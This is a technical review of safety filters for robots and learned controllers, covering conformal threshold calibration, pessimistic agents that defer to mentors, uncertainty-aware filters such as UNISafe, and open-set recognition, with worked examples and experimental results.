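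In the car simulation, the margin depends on how failure is defined as well as on α, which limits how often the filter may miss a failure. When the researchers labelled positions within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres of a forbidden point as failures, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres respectively.

Mootz and colleagues measured how many actions a filter refuses at a calibrated threshold. In their simulation, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with a block at a random position. The filter checks each action, a series of five pushes, and brakes the ball if it refuses the action. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches the block or a wall during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The researchers took one hazard from each of 598 recorded episodes, so for a permitted miss rate of 2% the threshold was the 11th-lowest score. The table gives the results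 for a filter that reads the exact positions and speeds from the simulator.

| Permitted miss rate | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 2% | 26% |
| 1% | 38% |
| 0.5% | 50% |
| 0.2% | 60% |

At 0.2%, the threshold is the lowest score among all 598 hazards, so a single hazard that the classifier mistakes for a fairly safe action sets the threshold for everything else. The resulting false-alarm rate varies a good deal between systems. Luo and colleagues calibrated a driver warning system on real driving data and report false-alarm rates below 1% for many settings.

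The share of justified refusals still depends on how common hazards are. In the maze, where the ball moved at random, about 17% of actions were hazards, so at the 5% level slightly more than half of the filter's refusals would stop a real hazard.

### How many hazards the designer needs

The threshold has to be at least the lowest recorded score, so k must be at least 1. A miss rate of δ therefore requires n recorded hazards, where n ≥ 1/δ − 1. A miss rate of 5% requires 19 recorded hazards, 1% requires 99, and one in a million requires 999,999.

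A filter built from too few recorded hazards can guarantee a low miss rate only by refusing nearly everything. Luo and colleagues prove this for warning systems that use only the order of the scores, and they conjecture that it holds for all others. With T recorded hazards and a permitted miss rate ε, a system that uses only the order must raise a false alarm in at least a share 1 − (T + 1)ε of safe situations, however safe the machine is. With 999 recorded hazards and a permitted miss rate of one in a million, that share is 99.9%.

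The filter's miss rate can be higher than the accident rate set as the target for the whole machine. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) shows that the chance of an accident without a warning is at most the filter's miss rate multiplied by the chance that the machine gets into danger. If one run in 1,000 is dangerous and the goal is one unwarned accident per million runs, a miss rate of one in 1,000 is enough, and calibrating the filter to that rate takes 999 hazards. But collecting that many hazards takes about a million runs. If danger is rarer, the designer needs fewer hazards but each takes more runs to find, so the total stays at about a million runs.

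Simulation can produce hazards much faster, and then the guarantee applies to hazards like those in the simulator.

Conformal calibration still needs fewer recorded hazards than the alternatives. The standard formula that Luo and colleagues use requires about 600 to show with 95% confidence that a fixed warning system misses at most 5% of hazards. That figure somewhat overstates the difference, because an exact calculation requires only 59 if the system catches all of them. The conformal method requires 19, but its guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over possible calibration sets, with no stated confidence for the set that the designer has.

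### Calibrating on hazards or on normal data

The same argument works with safe actions in place of hazards. With 199 recorded safe actions, the designer can set the threshold at the tenth-highest danger score and refuse only actions that score above it. A new safe action has a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold, so this method limits false interventions. Feldman and colleagues note that anomaly detectors usually calibrate this way, whereas their own system calibrates on hazards to limit misses.

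Each method limits only one type of error. A threshold set using hazard data may block most safe actions, as in the last row of the table, while one set using normal data may miss most hazards. Because the designer can set only one threshold, both error rates can be kept low only if the scores separate hazards from safe actions well.

Normal data are far easier to collect. Limiting false interventions to one in 1,000 safe actions takes only 999 recorded safe actions. A working machine that makes ten checks a second records that many within minutes, although checks so close together are not independent. The rate of false interventions also has to be very low, because they accumulate. At ten checks a second, a 5% rate means one every two seconds on average. Misses don't accumulate in the same way. Feldman and colleagues calibrate on the state in which each dangerous run first became unsafe,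 and any earlier check is another chance to warn.

They also compared scores in a simulation of a small drone flying among obstacles that its planner had no information about. One score measured unfamiliarity as the distance between the drone's state and recorded safe flights. Another compared the distance to the nearest recorded crash with the distance to the nearest safe flight. Both kept the promised miss rate because the researchers calibrated them on 25 crashes. But the unfamiliarity score raised many more false alarms, because a new flight could start far from every recorded safe one without being in danger.

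### Kinds of event that the records lack

A 5% bound limits the average miss rate over all hazards in the calibration set, so common hazards count for more than rare ones. If one hazard in 25 is a child stepping out from behind a parked car, a filter can miss every such child and still stay within the bound.

Mootz and colleagues observed a milder case. One of their filters used the planner's own compressed representation of the camera image, which did not retain the block's position. With its threshold set for a 2% miss rate, the filter accepted 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of those that existed only because of the block. The calibration set contained hazards of this kind, but too few to move the threshold.

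For hazards the designer can name, one remedy is Mondrian conformal prediction, a variant that sorts the examples into categories and calibrates each category separately. Each category then needs its own 1/δ − 1 examples, and the filter must be able to identify the category of a new case.

An unforeseen kind of event has no examples. Putting n = 0 into the data requirement gives δ ≥ 1, so the method cannot guarantee a miss rate below 100% for it unless the filter rejects everything. In terms of ranks, a new kind of hazard is not equally likely to take each of the 200 places. All such hazards might score lower than any on record, or all might score higher, and there is no way to tell which from the records.

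Calibrating the threshold on normal data fixes how often ordinary cases raise an alarm, but a new kind of event will raise one only if the score happens to respond to it. The image detectors that Li and colleagues tested had thresholds calibrated this way and still accepted most unfamiliar images. A bound on false interventions doesn't cover new events either. A harmless kind of event missing from the normal data, such as a street parade, may trigger the filter every time.

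### Exchangeability and how it fails

The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the recorded cases and the new one is equally likely. This is a weaker requirement than independent draws from a single source. Luo and colleagues give the example of moments from one car journey. These are not independent because they resemble one another, but each can still be exchangeable with calibration examples from many other journeys.

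If the developers tune the monitor on the calibration hazards, they break the assumption before the filter is switched on, because the monitor will score those hazards higher than new ones. The threshold will then be too high, and the filter will miss more hazards than it should. Mootz and colleagues therefore require the developers to settle how the monitor scores hazards before they see the calibration hazards.

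The calculated miss rate can become wrong if conditions change after deployment. Suppose the car approaching an obstacle at 72 km/h has a monitor that scores danger by how little road remains. On a dry road, every recorded hazard at this speed has less than 19.4 metres remaining. On a wet road, the car needs 34 metres to stop, so distances between 19.4 and 34 metres are also hazardous. These new hazards all score lower than any recorded one, so the filter will accept them, although the calculation still gives a miss rate of 5%.

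In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested a similar change in simulation. They trained a model of a car's motion on 1,500 drives, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as it had in training. In their demonstration, earlier learned filters, including UNISafe, which treats unfamiliar states as unsafe, let the car hit an obstacle. The filters' safety estimates had barely responded to the change.

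Luo and colleagues reply that a designer can collect new examples after a change, since about 50 hazards were enough in most of their experiments. That works if somebody notices the change and can collect that many hazards under the new conditions without causing accidents. Some filters, such as the one in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), instead update the threshold as they run, but this bounds the long-run average error, not the chance of missing the next hazard.

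The filter itself can also change the conditions. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes a circular problem for robots that move among people or other vehicles. If a car starts to keep larger gaps, other drivers may cut in more often, and the recorded behaviour no longer matches what the car meets. New records would lead to a new threshold, which would change the drivers' behaviour again. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) proposes changing the controller in rounds, working out the largest shift each change could cause, and calibrating for it. This requires some limit on how strongly the surroundings can react.

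Even without other people, a filter's interventions distort the records it collects. The filter overrides the hazards it recognises, so the only hazards observed to end badly are those it accepted, all of which scored below the threshold. Suppose a designer gathers 199 such misses from a filter with a 5% miss rate and recalibrates on them, again choosing the tenth-lowest score. The new filter will accept only 5% of the hazards that the old one accepted, or 0.25% of all hazards, making it about 20 times as strict as the designer intended. In the maze, lowering the miss rate from 5% to 0.2% raised the share of safe actions refused from 16% to 60%.

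One way around these problems is to test the machine and its filter together. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) describes such a test, which counts failures in new runs that start from the conditions expected in service, with the filter switched on. If 1,000 independent runs produce no failures, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of runs will fail. The result already includes the effects of the filter's interventions. It applies only to that filter with that threshold, so the designer has to repeat the test with new runs after any adjustment.

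## Acting as if the unfamiliar were unsafe

An alarm for an unfamiliar input is usually weak evidence of danger, and designers cannot calibrate a threshold on hazards that nobody has recorded. The controller still has to respond when the alarm goes off. Weak evidence can justify a precaution if the precaution has only minor drawbacks and the possible harm is large.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

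The test for overreaction also shows when to intervene. As before, p and q are the chances of harm without and with the intervention, H is the size of the harm, and C is the loss from the intervention itself. The expected loss is pH if the controller continues and C + qH if it intervenes, so it should intervene when (p − q)H > C, or equivalently when p > q + C/H.

Suppose again that H is 1,000 and C is 1. If the fallback is perfectly safe, the controller should intervene when p is above 0.001. If the fallback carries a 0.002 risk of the same harm, that threshold triples to 0.003.

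These thresholds are low enough that a mediocre alarm can change what the controller should do. Suppose a monitor is eight times as likely to raise an alarm in a dangerous situation as in a harmless one, which is slightly better than the image detectors that Li and colleagues tested. If one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, an alarm raises the risk to about 0.8%, and the controller should intervene with either fallback. If one in 5,000 is dangerous, the risk after an alarm is 0.16%, and the controller should intervene only if it has the perfectly safe fallback. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, the risk is 0.08%, and the controller should carry on despite the alarm.

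An unfamiliar condition often raises the risk of intervening as well as the risk of not intervening. A wet road makes it riskier to keep driving towards an obstacle, but it also makes braking less reliable. If a condition raises both risks by the same amount, it gives no reason to intervene.

The rule needs a value for p, but nobody can count how often an unforeseen condition leads to harm. Sometimes a rough range is enough. A designer who is confident that p lies between 0.01 and 0.5 should have the controller intervene with either fallback, and one who is confident that p is below 0.0005 should not. A range from 0.0002 to 0.02 contains both thresholds, so the designer needs another principle to decide whether the controller should intervene.

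### Worst-case reasoning

One such principle is to judge each action by the worst case the designer considers possible. If p could be as high as 0.02 and the fallback is perfectly safe, continuing could have an expected loss of 20, compared with 1 for intervening, so the controller should intervene.

That answer applies worst-case reasoning to continuing but not to the fallback. In a condition that nobody foresaw, the designer can't rule out disaster from the fallback either. A car that brakes for a strange object may be hit from behind, and a robot arm that freezes may drop what it is holding. If the worst case is certain harm whatever the controller does, the loss is 1,000 for continuing and 1,001 for intervening. Worst-case reasoning then favours continuing only because intervening adds 1 to the loss, and no evidence about the strange object would change the result.

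If the designer may imagine anything, every action can end in disaster, and comparing worst cases no longer helps the designer choose between actions. The "agnostic" model that Hsu and colleagues describe, in which any state may follow any other, fails for the same reason. As some experimental support for this objection, Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, cite work by Gaskett from 2003 in which extreme pessimism in learning agents did more harm than good.

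### Pessimism with a limit

Cohen and Hutter limit the worst case to reasonably probable possibilities. They study an idealised agent that acts, observes the result and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent assigns probabilities to a set of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how observations and rewards depend on everything that has happened so far. At each step it selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. A higher β includes less probable models and makes the agent more cautious.

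An agent like this avoids anything new, so it needs a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe, to show it what is worth doing. When the mentor seems likely to earn more than the agent's own worst-case value, the agent will, with some probability, let the mentor choose the action. It always defers to the mentor when the worst-case value of every action is zero, meaning that every option looks disastrous.

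The main safety result concerns any event E that has not yet happened. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

the agent will never be the one to cause E for the first time. Here w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world-model. The number c compares this with the initial probability of a "twin" model, in which everything happens as in the true world until E occurs and the reward is zero forever afterwards.

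The proof depends on the twin and the true model predicting the same observations until E happens, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change before then. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models that the agent considers, and the worst-case value of causing E is zero. The agent then either does something else or defers to the mentor.

The product c × w is the twin's initial probability. If this probability is one in 10,000, a 99% assurance requires 1 − β to be no more than one in a million. Experience gathered while the mentor is in charge can ease this requirement, because it raises the probability of the true model and the twin's probability rises with it.

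The proof doesn't depend on E being bad, which is the strength of the result because the designers don't have to describe the catastrophe they want to avoid. But the same pessimism also holds the agent back from causing harmless and useful events that have never happened before. The protection against E ends once E has happened, even if the mentor caused it.

The assumptions are strong. The agent's models must include the true world, its models of the mentor must include the mentor's policy, and the real rewards must never fall below some positive minimum. A program must be able to recognise E within the computing limits that define the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter consider the first assumption harmless if the agent considers a large enough class of computable models, but acknowledge that this makes the calculation intractable. A practical safety filter has one model or a handful, none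 of which describes an unknown condition correctly.

The guarantee also requires a mentor who would not cause the catastrophe. The mentor's task is easier than ordinary supervision, because a mentor only has to avoid taking a dangerous sequence of actions, while a supervisor has to recognise one in time to stop the agent.

A pessimistic agent can learn to do better than its mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero. In a toy example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

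*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) reaches a similar result with a simpler agent. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models also allow a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of high rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and much to lose. Suppose a familiar action is worth 0.9 and a new one is worth 1, except that with probability r it yields −L forever. The new action is better only if r is below 0.1/(L + 1), which is one in 10,000 when L is 999. This condition is the cost inequality again, with the forgone 0.1 as the cost of caution.

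This agent hands control to a mentor whenever its best predicted value falls to −1 or below. It also does so at random to learn from the mentor. The probability that it starts a random handover at any given step falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million. Ebtekar and Cohen prove a rate at which the agent catches up with its best mentor, whereas the earlier work showed only that it eventually would. Their safety bound is also tighter, because it does not depend on the environment's complexity. Their approach still requires a safe mentor, and no computer can run their idealised agent exactly.

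### Adding the unfamiliar to the failure set

Roboticists have built cruder versions of the same idea for machines that may have no mentor available. *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (Maguire, Ketz and colleagues, 2021) uses a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary camera images. The network reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly, so a large reconstruction error is a sign of novelty. When the system forecasts an error above a set limit, it takes over and searches for actions that reduce the error or at least slow its growth. In a simulated car, it took less than two seconds to find a response to objects absent from its training.

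Maguire and colleagues argue that reducing the error should make the machine relatively safe by returning it to states that its normal policy can handle. Their example is an aircraft that becomes hard to control close to the ground and climbs back to milder conditions. But the climb makes the aircraft safer because the air higher up is easier to fly in, not because the conditions there are familiar. A car that swerves into the next lane to restore a familiar view may hit a lorry.

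*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) builds the idea into a safety filter called UNISafe. The filter relies on a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state and predicts how each action will change it. The filter can test actions in the world model without risk to the robot, but the predictions may be nonsense where the training data are thin. In one example, a simulated car drives into a danger zone absent from the data, and the world model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction will let the car go ahead.

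UNISafe looks for such errors with an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same prediction task from different random starting points. The version for a robot arm uses five networks. Each network predicts the centre and width of a bell curve for the next latent state. The networks tend to learn similar curves where data are plentiful, but the curves may differ where data are too sparse to make them agree.

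The disagreement score is the spread of the networks' combined prediction minus the average spread of their separate predictions. Each separate prediction is a probability curve whose width represents aleatoric uncertainty, so the subtraction should leave only the epistemic part. Suppose two networks predict where a block will come to rest. If their curves are identical, the score is 0, however wide the curves are. If each curve has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre and the centres are 2 centimetres apart, the score is 0.38. If the standard deviation is 5 centimetres, the same gap gives a score of only 0.02, because ordinary scatter could easily account for it.

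Conformal calibration on held-out runs then sets a threshold for the score. For block tasks in simulation, a new run from the same source has at least a 95% chance of staying below the threshold in at least 95% of its steps. Like any threshold set on normal data, this one limits only false alarms.

Any transition that scores above the limit then joins the failure set. Every state has a safety margin, the smaller of two numbers. One comes from a classifier trained on labelled failures. The other is κ(ε − u), where u is the disagreement score, ε is the limit and κ is a positive constant. If either number is negative, the state counts as a failure, so a prediction that the filter can't rely on is treated the same way as a fallen block.

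Finally, reachability analysis works out which states still leave the robot a way to avoid the enlarged failure set. In simplified form, the value of a state z is

V(z) = min{margin of z, highest V that any action can reach next}.

The value V is the smallest safety margin the robot would meet if it always took the best available action. A negative value means every course of action leads either to a known failure or to unfamiliar states. The researchers approximated V by reinforcement learning inside the world model, which also produced a fallback policy. When a proposed action would lead to a state with too low a value, the filter uses the fallback instead. Because the fallback learned from the same margins, it steers towards familiar states as well as away from known failures.

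Seo and colleagues also describe a version that stops the robot and calls for a human when even the fallback's action exceeds the limit. This resembles handing over to a mentor, as long as the robot can safely stay stopped while it waits.

UNISafe uses neither H nor C. In effect, it sets p to 1 for every unfamiliar transition and assumes that intervening has no downside. It may give the same answer as the cost inequality when harm is severe and interruptions cause little disruption, but it doesn't check whether either condition holds.

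### What the caution costs

In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model had learned from 3,000 recorded runs, some safe and some not. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 random starting conditions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
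| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate compared with no filter. About two-thirds of the avoided failures became successes, and the rest became unfinished tasks. UNISafe had 100 fewer failures and 70 more unfinished tasks per 1,000 runs than the filter for known failures. It is the better choice of the two if a failure is more than 0.7 times as bad as an unfinished task.

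The version in the last row measures how far apart the networks' central predictions are, without subtracting the scatter they expect. It failed slightly less often but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. Seo and colleagues call it overly conservative, but that depends on how much worse a failure is than an unfinished task. Per 1,000 runs, it had 20 fewer failures than the main version and 200 more unfinished tasks. If the reduction in failures is real, this version is preferable when a failure is more than ten times as bad as an unfinished task, which is unlikely for toy blocks but would be true for a machine working near people. With samples of this size, the two-point drop in failures could easily have arisen by chance, though the 20-point rise in unfinished tasks is unlikely to have.

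The number of stalls the filter causes also depends on the policy it supervises. When the researchers replaced the first policy with one trained to imitate 200 safe runs, UNISafe cut failures from 44% to 15%. Most of the prevented failures became stalls, with unfinished tasks rising from 4% to 28% and successes only from 52% to 57%.

The researchers had a real robot replay 50 recorded Jenga runs in which the tower had collapsed. The failure rate was 8% with UNISafe and 82% with the filter for known failures. This is good evidence that UNISafe can catch hazards that the other filter misses. The test can't show how often UNISafe interrupts harmless actions, because every replayed run was dangerous.

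### Safe places that the filter will not enter

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* criticises UNISafe as potentially too conservative, because it bars the machine from unseen regions even when entering them would be safe. The paper favours a threshold that adjusts during operation.

UNISafe's own experiments with a simulated car support the criticism. In one, the car had to avoid two strips at the edges of its area. The 1,000 training drives never entered these strips, so the danger zone was unfamiliar by design. UNISafe classed 7% of safe states as unsafe and 5% of unsafe states as safe. Raising the limit on disagreement by 0.3 made the filter accept more than half of the unsafe states, and lowering it by 0.3 made the filter reject 15% of the safe ones.

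In another experiment, the obstacle stood in the middle and the car could avoid it by driving out of the mapped square. The area outside was safe but unfamiliar, so the usual penalty would have discouraged the car from leaving. The researchers tracked the car's true position during training and switched the penalty off outside the square. They could do this because they knew that the area was safe, but designers cannot write such an exemption for a condition they have not foreseen.

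Cao and Bansal found the same problem on a harder task, in which a robot arm worked near a vase under conditions that differed from its training. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of the methods they compared, but it often left the task unfinished. The disagreement score repeatedly crossed the limit, so the fallback kept taking over and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal suspect that ensembles disagree more readily in such tasks than in the simple car simulation, because the arm has more possible movements, more complex images and more varied contact with objects.

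In the slippery-zone demonstration described earlier, UNISafe had the opposite fault and intervened too little. The filter's caution in these two tests depended on how readily the networks disagreed, which was a poor measure of the danger.

Seo and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their statistical assurance covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, not the whole filter, which also depends on approximate reinforcement learning. The networks in the ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction, even in familiar regions. Because the ensemble is separate from the world model, it may not reflect the world model's actual uncertainty. The method also assumes that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state. Finally, it assumes that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear during operation, which excludes many of the conditions for which a designer might want such a filter.

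### Widening the familiar region

The usual reply to the objection that this approach is too conservative is that more data can enlarge the familiar region. Seo and colleagues tested the effect of more data in the car simulation with the central obstacle, combining 1,000 careful drives with different numbers of random ones. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe states and of unsafe states that a filter classifies correctly. With 10 random drives, UNISafe scored 0.93 and the filter that ignored uncertainty scored 0.79. With 500, both scored 0.97. Once the data covered the danger zone, treating unfamiliar states as unsafe made no difference to accuracy. But about 7% of the data in that larger set came from inside the obstacle, and a real car would have to crash to collect such data.

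*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) lets a machine collect data while a filter keeps it away from failures and from regions where its model is highly uncertain. As new data improve the model, the region of low uncertainty grows and the filter becomes less conservative. In simulations of balancing a pole on a moving cart and controlling a walking robot, the method reduced failures by two orders of magnitude compared with established methods for safe learning.

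*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) uses a related design that plans ahead and requires every predicted outcome to stay within the accurately modelled region. Its learner performed about as well on common benchmarks as a standard one without the filter. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026), an overview that covers both methods, argues that the usual alternative, keeping the average harm from failures below a set limit, is often not good enough.

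This kind of growth starts at the edge of what the machine has already learned, so a safe region on the far side of a highly uncertain one may stay off limits indefinitely. More data also won't help if the filter's representation discards the relevant information. Mootz and colleagues point out that a safe state and an unsafe one can map to the same latent state, so the filter has to treat them alike. If it is calibrated to miss very few hazards, it will reject both. Of the three designs they compared, the one with a separate encoder for safety rejected the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

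The calculation also changes if the controller can learn. Suppose an unfamiliar condition has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, one trial would settle whether it is, H and C are still 1,000 and 1, and the fallback is perfectly safe. For a single encounter the controller should intervene, since continuing has an expected loss of 5 and intervening has a loss of 1. If the machine will meet the same condition ten times, intervening every time has a total loss of 10. Continuing once has an expected loss of about 5 and, if nothing bad happens, makes the other nine interventions unnecessary.

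This argument for experimenting weakens when a failure would be irreversible and the harm is hard to bound. Ebtekar and Cohen note that to be sure of eventually learning the best policy in a general environment, an agent must try every possible sequence of actions, including ones it can't recover from. They therefore leave exploration to the mentors. For a car, the equivalent is to have a trained driver run the trial on a closed track, which can settle the same question with much less at stake.

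## Why controllers that cannot represent the unknown overreact

UNISafe's designers chose to make it refuse unfamiliar actions, but other controllers do this without being designed to. Their models cannot register that something outside the model is happening, so the controller has to treat a strange event as one of the things its model does contain, and sometimes the closest match is a hazard.

### A list without "something else"

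Suppose a car's monitor recognises two situations, "clear" and "obstacle", and gives them prior probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. It then receives an odd reading, of a type that a clear road produces one time in a million and an obstacle one time in a thousand. Bayes' rule gives:

P(obstacle | reading) = (0.01 × 0.001) / (0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.000001) = 0.91

The monitor reports a 91% chance of an obstacle because "clear" fits the reading even worse than "obstacle" does. Neither fits well, since only one obstacle in a thousand produces a reading like this.

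We now move 0.01 of the prior probability from "clear" to a third explanation, "something else", which might be steam from a drain or dirt on the lens. This explanation produces such readings one time in a hundred.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of the reading | Product | Probability after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.98 | 0.000001 | 0.00000098 | 1% |
| Obstacle | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 9% |
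| Something else | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 90% |

The probability of "obstacle" has fallen from 91% to 9%, although its prior and likelihood are unchanged. The reading was strong evidence against a clear road, and with the shorter list, that counted as evidence for an obstacle.

With the longer list, whether the car should brake depends on how often "something else" causes harm. If that chance is h and an obstacle always causes harm, the total risk is about 0.09 + 0.90h, which ranges from 9% if "something else" is always harmless to 99% if it never is. The risk equals the original 91% when h is 0.91, so leaving "something else" off the list has the same effect as assuming it causes harm 91% of the time.

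Even a large error in the probability may not change the right decision. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as an emergency stop, as before, the car should brake whether the risk is 9% or 91%. Suppose instead that "something else" causes harm one time in a hundred, which makes the total risk about 10%. Braking is then an overreaction only if a collision is less than about ten times as bad as the stop. A controller using the short list brakes as long as a collision is at least 1.1 times as bad, so its error leads to the wrong decision only when the ratio is between about 1.1 and 10.

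One can object that the prior and likelihood for "something else" are invented. The likelihood is harder to defend because a catch-all explanation has to spread its probability over every reading it might produce. If the sensor can return a million different readings and the catch-all treats them as equally likely, each gets a likelihood of one in a million, and the probability of "obstacle" goes back up to 91%. The catch-all makes a difference only if the monitor groups readings into broad types, such as "matches no known pattern", and somebody can estimate how often unmodelled things produce that type.

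A monitor can get a warning without any catch-all. Under the two-item list, the total probability of the odd reading is about one in 91,000. Bayes' rule uses this number only as a divisor, but a monitor could keep it as a sign that the list may be incomplete. The sign is weak on its own, because at ten readings a second, something that rare would turn up about every two and a half hours even if the list were complete.

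### Declining to answer

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and a rejection has a penalty of c, the system gives its most probable answer when the chance that this answer is wrong is at most c, and otherwise rejects the input. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* presents this model as suited to safety-critical uses, where knowing when a classifier is likely to be wrong can matter as much as its average performance.

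In the two-item example, "obstacle" has a 9% chance of being wrong, so the monitor should reject the reading if c is below 0.09. If both likelihoods were 1,000 times smaller, the reading would be nearly impossible under either explanation, but the probabilities would stay at 91% and 9% and the rule would give the same answer. Chow's rule can therefore accept an input that resembles neither known class, even though it rejects one that falls between the two.

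*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule also needs correct probabilities to give the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each class when the estimates are wrong. A missing explanation is one cause of incorrect probabilities. Separate thresholds could require a higher probability before the monitor reports an obstacle, but the probabilities would still add up to 1 over the two known classes.

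Chow's abstract notes that an operator can calculate the error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without a record of the right answers. This method fails for the same reason. If new kinds of object keep arriving and the classifier gives each a confident label, the calculation counts most of those labels as right.

Open-set recognition deals with inputs from classes that were absent from training. An ordinary classifier divides all possible inputs among the classes it knows, as *Managing the unknown* (2023) explains, so the cat-and-dog network described earlier has to label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog.

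Researchers in this field try to limit what they call open space risk. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) defines it for each class as a ratio:

open space risk = (space given to the class that lies far from known data) / (all space given to the class)

If a classifier assigns ten units of space to "lorry" and only two of them lie near lorries in its training data, the open space risk is 0.8. If a stricter classifier assigns three units, two of them near known lorries, the risk falls to 0.33. A training method balances this ratio against errors on the known classes, since too tight a region would exclude real lorries.

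The balance is hard to achieve. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) reports that the first proposed method, the 1-vs-Set machine, shrank the region for each known class but left it unbounded. The method could therefore still accept inputs arbitrarily far from the training data. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) adds that open space risk is often hard to analyse quantitatively, because training provides no information about the unknown classes.

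Open space risk measures how much of the space far from known examples a recogniser assigns to known classes, not how much harm results. Even if a perfect open-set recogniser labelled the odd reading "unknown", the car would still need a rule for responding to unknown readings. If that rule is to brake, the car will brake just as it would have without the recogniser, and only the log entry will differ.

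### States that share a representation

A designer can at least inspect and extend a list of explanations. Learned filters often have a gap that is harder to see. The encoder, the network that turns camera images into a latent state, can assign nearly the same numbers to a safe situation and a dangerous one, and the filter then has to treat them alike.

Mootz and colleagues measure how many safe actions a filter must refuse for this reason. They group recorded actions into cells of similar actions taken from similar latent states, and define the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. They prove that any filter that makes a single decision for each cell and accepts none of the recorded hazards must refuse at least that share of the safe actions.

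To prove the bound, let cell j contain a_j safe actions and b_j hazards. The filter must refuse every cell in which b_j is at least 1 to avoid accepting a hazard. Refusing a cell also refuses all its safe actions, so the number of safe actions refused is at least the sum of a_j over those cells. Dividing that sum by the total number of safe actions gives the overlap. A filter that refuses only those cells reaches this minimum, so no better bound is possible.

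In a simple example, 100 safe actions and 20 hazards fall into three cells. The first has 50 safe actions and no hazards, the second has 30 safe actions and one hazard, and the third has 20 safe actions and 19 hazards. To block every hazard, the filter must refuse the second and third cells, which hold half of the safe actions, so the overlap is 50%. If it may miss one hazard in 20, it can accept the second cell and refuse only 20% of safe actions. Blocking the one hazard in the second cell therefore causes 30 of the 50 false interventions.

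Two recorded actions almost never have the same latent state, so the overlap can only be counted by grouping states into cells. Larger cells mix more safe actions with hazards and raise the overlap. Extra data can also raise it when the cells are fixed, because one new hazard is enough to make the safe actions in its cell count as overlapping. The overlap is therefore more useful for comparing encoders at the same cell size than as an absolute number.

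Filters in actual use apply a trained classifier to the exact latent state rather than deciding cell by cell, so they can separate hazards from safe actions within a cell. But when two situations have the same latent state, a proposed action gets the same decision in both, however good the classifier is. A second encoder can recover information the first discarded, but not information the camera never recorded.

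### Overlap and refusals in the maze

Mootz and colleagues tested this in the maze described earlier, where a planner steers a ball past a block at a random position. They compared three encoders. The first belonged to the planner's world model and had learned only to predict what happens next. The second had the same design but was also trained on labels for safe and dangerous actions. The third was a separate, smaller encoder trained only on those labels. Conformal calibration set every filter to miss 2% of hazards. The table also includes a filter that reads the exact state, including the block's position, from the simulator.

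| What the filter reads | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Exact state | – | 26% | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| World model's encoder | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Same design, with safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

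With the world model's encoder, nearly every safe action shared a cell with a hazard. The filter using this encoder refused almost twice as many safe actions as the filter using the separate encoder, and the planner reached 39% of reachable goals instead of 72%. The encoder's input images showed the block, but the latent state didn't retain the block's position. Adding safety labels to the world model's training hardly helped.

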